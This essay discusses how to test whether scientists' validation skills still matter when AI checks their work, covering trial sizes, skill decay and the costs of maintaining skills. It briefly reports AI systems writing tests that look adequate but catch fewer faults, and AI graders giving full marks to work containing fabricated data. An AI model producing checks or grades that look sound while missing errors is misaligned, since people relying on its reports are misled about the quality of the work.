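Suppose people with a skill detect 65% of seeded errors and people without it detect 50%. A small trial could easily miss this difference by chance. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of finding a real difference, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of judgments each group has to make is then roughly

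(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives about 170. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.15 is the difference to detect.

These judgments have to be independent. A careful person will tend to find many errors and a careless one few, so ten judgments from one person provide less information than one judgment each from ten people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgments, each group would need about 320 judgments, or 32 people checking ten errors each. The errors also need to vary, because if all 170 people looked for the same reversed sign, researchers would learn only how well people find that one error. To find out whether AI narrows the gap between the groups by 15 points, researchers would have to roughly double the number of judgments per group again, because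 they would be comparing two differences.

A single laboratory can't run such a trial, but a university or funder could. Laboratories could also share a collection of faulty analyses, as long as they kept it out of AI training data.

### Following people over time

A trial with seeded errors shows how much a skill contributes to validation now. To find out how fast people lose the skill, researchers have to track both how much people practise it and how well they detect errors without AI. Gan and Gan propose giving teams an AI checker in random order, so that some teams are still working without it when others have had it for a year. Researchers would record how much checking each team does for itself, and at intervals take the AI away and test everyone on new seeded errors. If the teams that had not yet received the checker declined just as fast, the decline would have some other cause.

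No study of scientists has done this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people were more accurate while an AI helped them, but did increasingly badly on new questions immediately afterwards. No group worked without AI for the whole four weeks, so tiredness or harder questions might explain the decline. The same paper cites a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary school students, which estimated that AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. Students started using AI by choice and at different times, so this estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have done without it.

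Researchers have to measure unaided performance directly. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people's scores with AI overestimated how well they did on their own shortly afterwards. Confidence isn't a good substitute either, although Hümmer and colleagues interpret changes in it as an erosion of skill. A study should also record how long people spend checking. Margondai and colleagues note that the Polish colonoscopy study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, so nobody can tell whether the doctors had become less skilled or were working faster.

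Such studies have to be large or long. Gan and Gan calculate that a team's squared d′, estimated from 100 faulty and 100 sound analyses, has a standard error of about 0.8. That is precise enough to distinguish a team that detects half of errors from one that detects 90%, but not to detect the 0.37 that their simulated organisation would lose in one period without practice.

Laboratories can't just use a forgetting rate from another profession, because rates vary widely. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted rates to evidence from four fields, and the fastest was about 25 times the slowest. Pilots' hand skills faded much more slowly than what students had learned for an exam. These estimates are rough because they assume that the tools caused the whole decline in each case, including the disputed decline in colonoscopy.

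### Can judging replace producing?

A training trial could settle much of the argument between Cordasco, who thinks students can learn to judge work by judging it, and those who think students have to produce work themselves. Researchers would randomly assign beginners to three kinds of training of equal length. One group would analyse datasets from scratch without AI, another would judge finished analyses while a teacher corrected their judgements, and a third would repair broken analyses. All three groups would then look for deliberately planted errors in new work, right after training and again a year later.

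The test should include kinds of error that none of the students saw in training. Otherwise the students who had practised judging might do best because the test resembled their lessons. It should also include a raw dataset without any analysis, to find out who notices that the blank cells need explaining. Gan and Gan warn that equal hours of training don't guarantee equal learning, so a poor result might reflect bad teaching rather than a bad method.

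If the students who only judged analyses found as many errors as those who had produced them, a university could stop teaching students to produce analyses as preparation for validating them. If they found fewer, the university would have to decide whether the difference justified the extra time and money.

### When is a skill worth its upkeep?

Suppose a laboratory makes 40 serious errors a year. A trial shows that losing a skill would cut detection by 30 percentage points, so its people would miss 12 more errors. The laboratory's other checks miss a quarter of these, and each error that gets through costs $50,000:

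40 × 0.30 × 0.25 × $50,000 = $150,000 a year

Keeping people in practice costs $80,000 a year, so the laboratory should do it. Then a new checker comes out that misses only 2% of the 12 errors:

40 × 0.30 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $12,000 a year

The laboratory can now stop maintaining the skill and save $68,000 a year. At these prices, the skill is worth keeping only if the other checks miss more than about 13% of the errors.

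The laboratory has to measure this percentage on the errors that its people would miss without the skill. A supplier's figure for overall accuracy is not enough, because a checker that misses 2% of all errors might miss 25% of the errors in this group.

The estimates don't have to be very precise. If the trial used 170 independent judgments per group, the true fall in detection could plausibly be from 20 to 40 points. With the old checker, the yearly loss would be between $100,000 and $200,000, so the skill would be worth maintaining either way. The cost of an error is probably harder to estimate than the fall in detection. A laboratory that bore only 30% of that cost would count a loss of $45,000 and drop the skill.

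The laboratory should also consider that it may need the skill again. Suppose it drops the skill, and some years later a new kind of data makes the checker as unreliable as the old one. Retraining takes two years and costs $100,000, and the laboratory loses another $300,000 to errors in that time. The total is $400,000, compared with $160,000 if it had kept the skill. At a saving of $68,000 a year, the checker would have to work well for about three and a half years to make up the $240,000 difference, or about four and a half if nobody noticed the problem for the first year.

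If relearning took ten years because no teachers were left, the checker would have to last almost twelve years. A laboratory can drop a skill at any time but may be unable to recover it, which is a good reason to wait when the evidence about a new checker is thin. Keeping the skill for one more year while testing the checker would cost at most $68,000.

### Five skills to test

Researchers could ask the same questions about very different skills. For each skill, they need an error that someone using it might catch and another check that might catch the same error.

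| Skill | Error to plant | Other check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | A total ten times too large | A program that flags implausible values |
| Hand coding | A fault in code that passes its tests | Tests that an AI writes |
| Reading code | A line that discards blank cells | AI review, with a note on what a blank means |
| Experimental design | A comparison group that differs in some other way | AI review of the plan, or a small pilot study |
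| Bench technique | Two swapped samples | Control samples, or a repeat by another laboratory |

Estimation has come closest to being properly tested, because LaCour and colleagues gave students a faulty calculator, which in effect seeded errors, and more numerate students noticed more of them. In the first experiment, about 21% of students were suspicious of the wrong answer to the subtraction, while fewer than 2% of those with a working calculator re-entered the same problem. These figures give a d′ of roughly 1.3, so the students could somewhat distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but they rarely objected to either. The experiments didn't compare the students with any other check. A simple program could flag an age of 114, but somebody has to choose the limits for every new kind of quantity. Estimation also takes little effort to keep up, so it would be worthwhile even if it caught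 very few errors.

Automatic testing is the main alternative to relying on hand-coding skill to validate software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, finds that tests written by AI can look adequate while catching fewer faults than tests written by people. Much of this evidence comes from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. It also doesn't show that people have to write whole programs by hand to write good tests. A trial should therefore compare people who write code with people who only read, test and repair it. If the two groups catch the same errors, validation doesn't depend on writing code by hand.

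Finding errors by reading code may depend on what else the reader knows. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports tests in which AI models reviewed short programs, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule for century years, every time. When the bugs broke an unwritten convention, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The programs were few and very short, but the bird analysis also depended on an unwritten convention. A trial should therefore test programmers and ecologists separately, and give some of the AI reviewers a note explaining the blanks. If the note is enough for the AI to find the error every time, writing better notes would be cheaper than keeping people reading code.

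Errors in experimental design are harder to plant, because experts can disagree about whether a design is faulty. AI reviewers may also give them too little weight. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers made seven copies of a project on earthquake data and planted a different error in each. One error was to present an estimated association as a causal effect. The AI graders' average mark fell substantially for only one error, which was made-up data presented as a download. It fell from 95% to 14%, though one of the seven graders still gave full marks. Graders may have noticed the other errors and thought them minor, so marks are an imperfect measure of detection. But a laboratory that relied on the marks would have learned of only one error. Experimental design is a strong candidate for a skill that validation depends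 on, since a bad design can waste a year of work that no later check can rescue.

To test whether validation depends on bench technique, researchers would have to plant physical errors, such as swapped samples or a badly set instrument, in work where a mistake could do no harm. Control samples will catch some of these errors regardless of anyone's skill, so a trial would have to include problems that controls don't cover, such as cells that look slightly unhealthy. An experienced person is most likely to add something in these cases. Agents that work only on computers don't yet take away practice at the bench, though laboratory robots might.

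### Which results would favour each view?

The insurance view would gain support if people with a skill found many errors that AI and other checks missed, and still did so when they used AI themselves. It would gain more if their ability to find errors without AI declined as they practised less and took years to recover. The moving-up view would gain support if people without the skill found errors as well as people with it once both used AI, if people learned as much from judging work and getting feedback as from producing it, or if they remained as good at finding errors without practice.

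The results could easily be mixed. If people need to learn a skill once but keep most of its benefit for decades, universities should make students learn it, and their supervisors can stop practising. If skilled people do better only when the AI is unavailable, a small reserve of them may be enough. If a few hours of exercises each year keep people's ability to detect errors steady, the two sides have little left to argue about.

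A trial that finds no difference supports the moving-up view only if it was large enough to detect a difference that mattered. With the old checker, the laboratory in the example should keep the skill if losing it would cut detection by more than 16 points. A trial with 20 judgments per group would probably miss a drop of that size, and the researchers might wrongly report that the skill was useless.

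### What the tests would miss

Trials with seeded errors measure how well people find the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Litvak says it is unknown how the 100 errors he planted compare with the errors in real papers. If real errors are mostly subtler or stranger, a skill could look useless in a trial and still be valuable in practice.

Even LIGO's exercise contained unplanned errors. The team that made the false signal had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a reversed sign for one detector. As a result, the signal seemed to come from two black holes instead of a black hole and a neutron star, and from the wrong part of the sky. According to LIGO, the cause became clear within hours of the envelope being opened, once people could compare their results with what the team had meant to inject. Scientists studying a real signal have no record of the right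 answer to compare with their results.

Researchers could supplement seeded errors with real ones from papers that scientists later corrected or retracted, though these include only errors that somebody managed to find. They could also estimate how many errors remain, much as ecologists estimate a bird population by marking and releasing some birds and then checking what share of a later catch is marked. If one reviewer finds 20 errors in a set of papers, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, there are probably about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 errors in all, of which both reviewers missed about five. This assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If both tend to overlook omissions, the estimate will be too low.

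Testing one skill at a time can also mislead. The supervisor could have discovered the discarded blanks by reading the code, or become suspicious because the model used only 3,100 of the 4,000 counts. If he lost one of these skills, he might still catch the error with the other, so separate trials could suggest that neither was needed. A laboratory that let both lapse because of those trials would miss the error. Other skills are useful only together, as when someone must be able to read the code and also know what a blank means. Teaching either skill to people who lacked the other would show no benefit.

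The same is true of combinations of people and AI. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study scientists and their AI agents as pairs. They describe a computer scientist who wrote up a theorem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The AI planned and drafted the paper, while the scientist pointed out earlier work that the AI had missed and corrected a false assumption in one step of the proof. Testing either one alone would not have shown how well they could work together, though a single success doesn't show that a less expert person would have failed.

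An expert may also have no chance to help. Emami and colleagues let an agent ask its user questions during ten research tasks and encouraged it to do so. It asked one question in total. If an agent doesn't ask what a blank cell means, a trial might find that knowing the answer makes no difference, when the problem is how the agent and the person work together.

People can have or lack five skills in 32 combinations, so a full trial with 170 judgments per combination would take 5,440 judgments. Researchers could start with the skills that people are likely to lose together. An agent that analyses data takes over estimation, coding and code reading at once, so a sensible first trial would compare people who have all three skills with people who have none of them.
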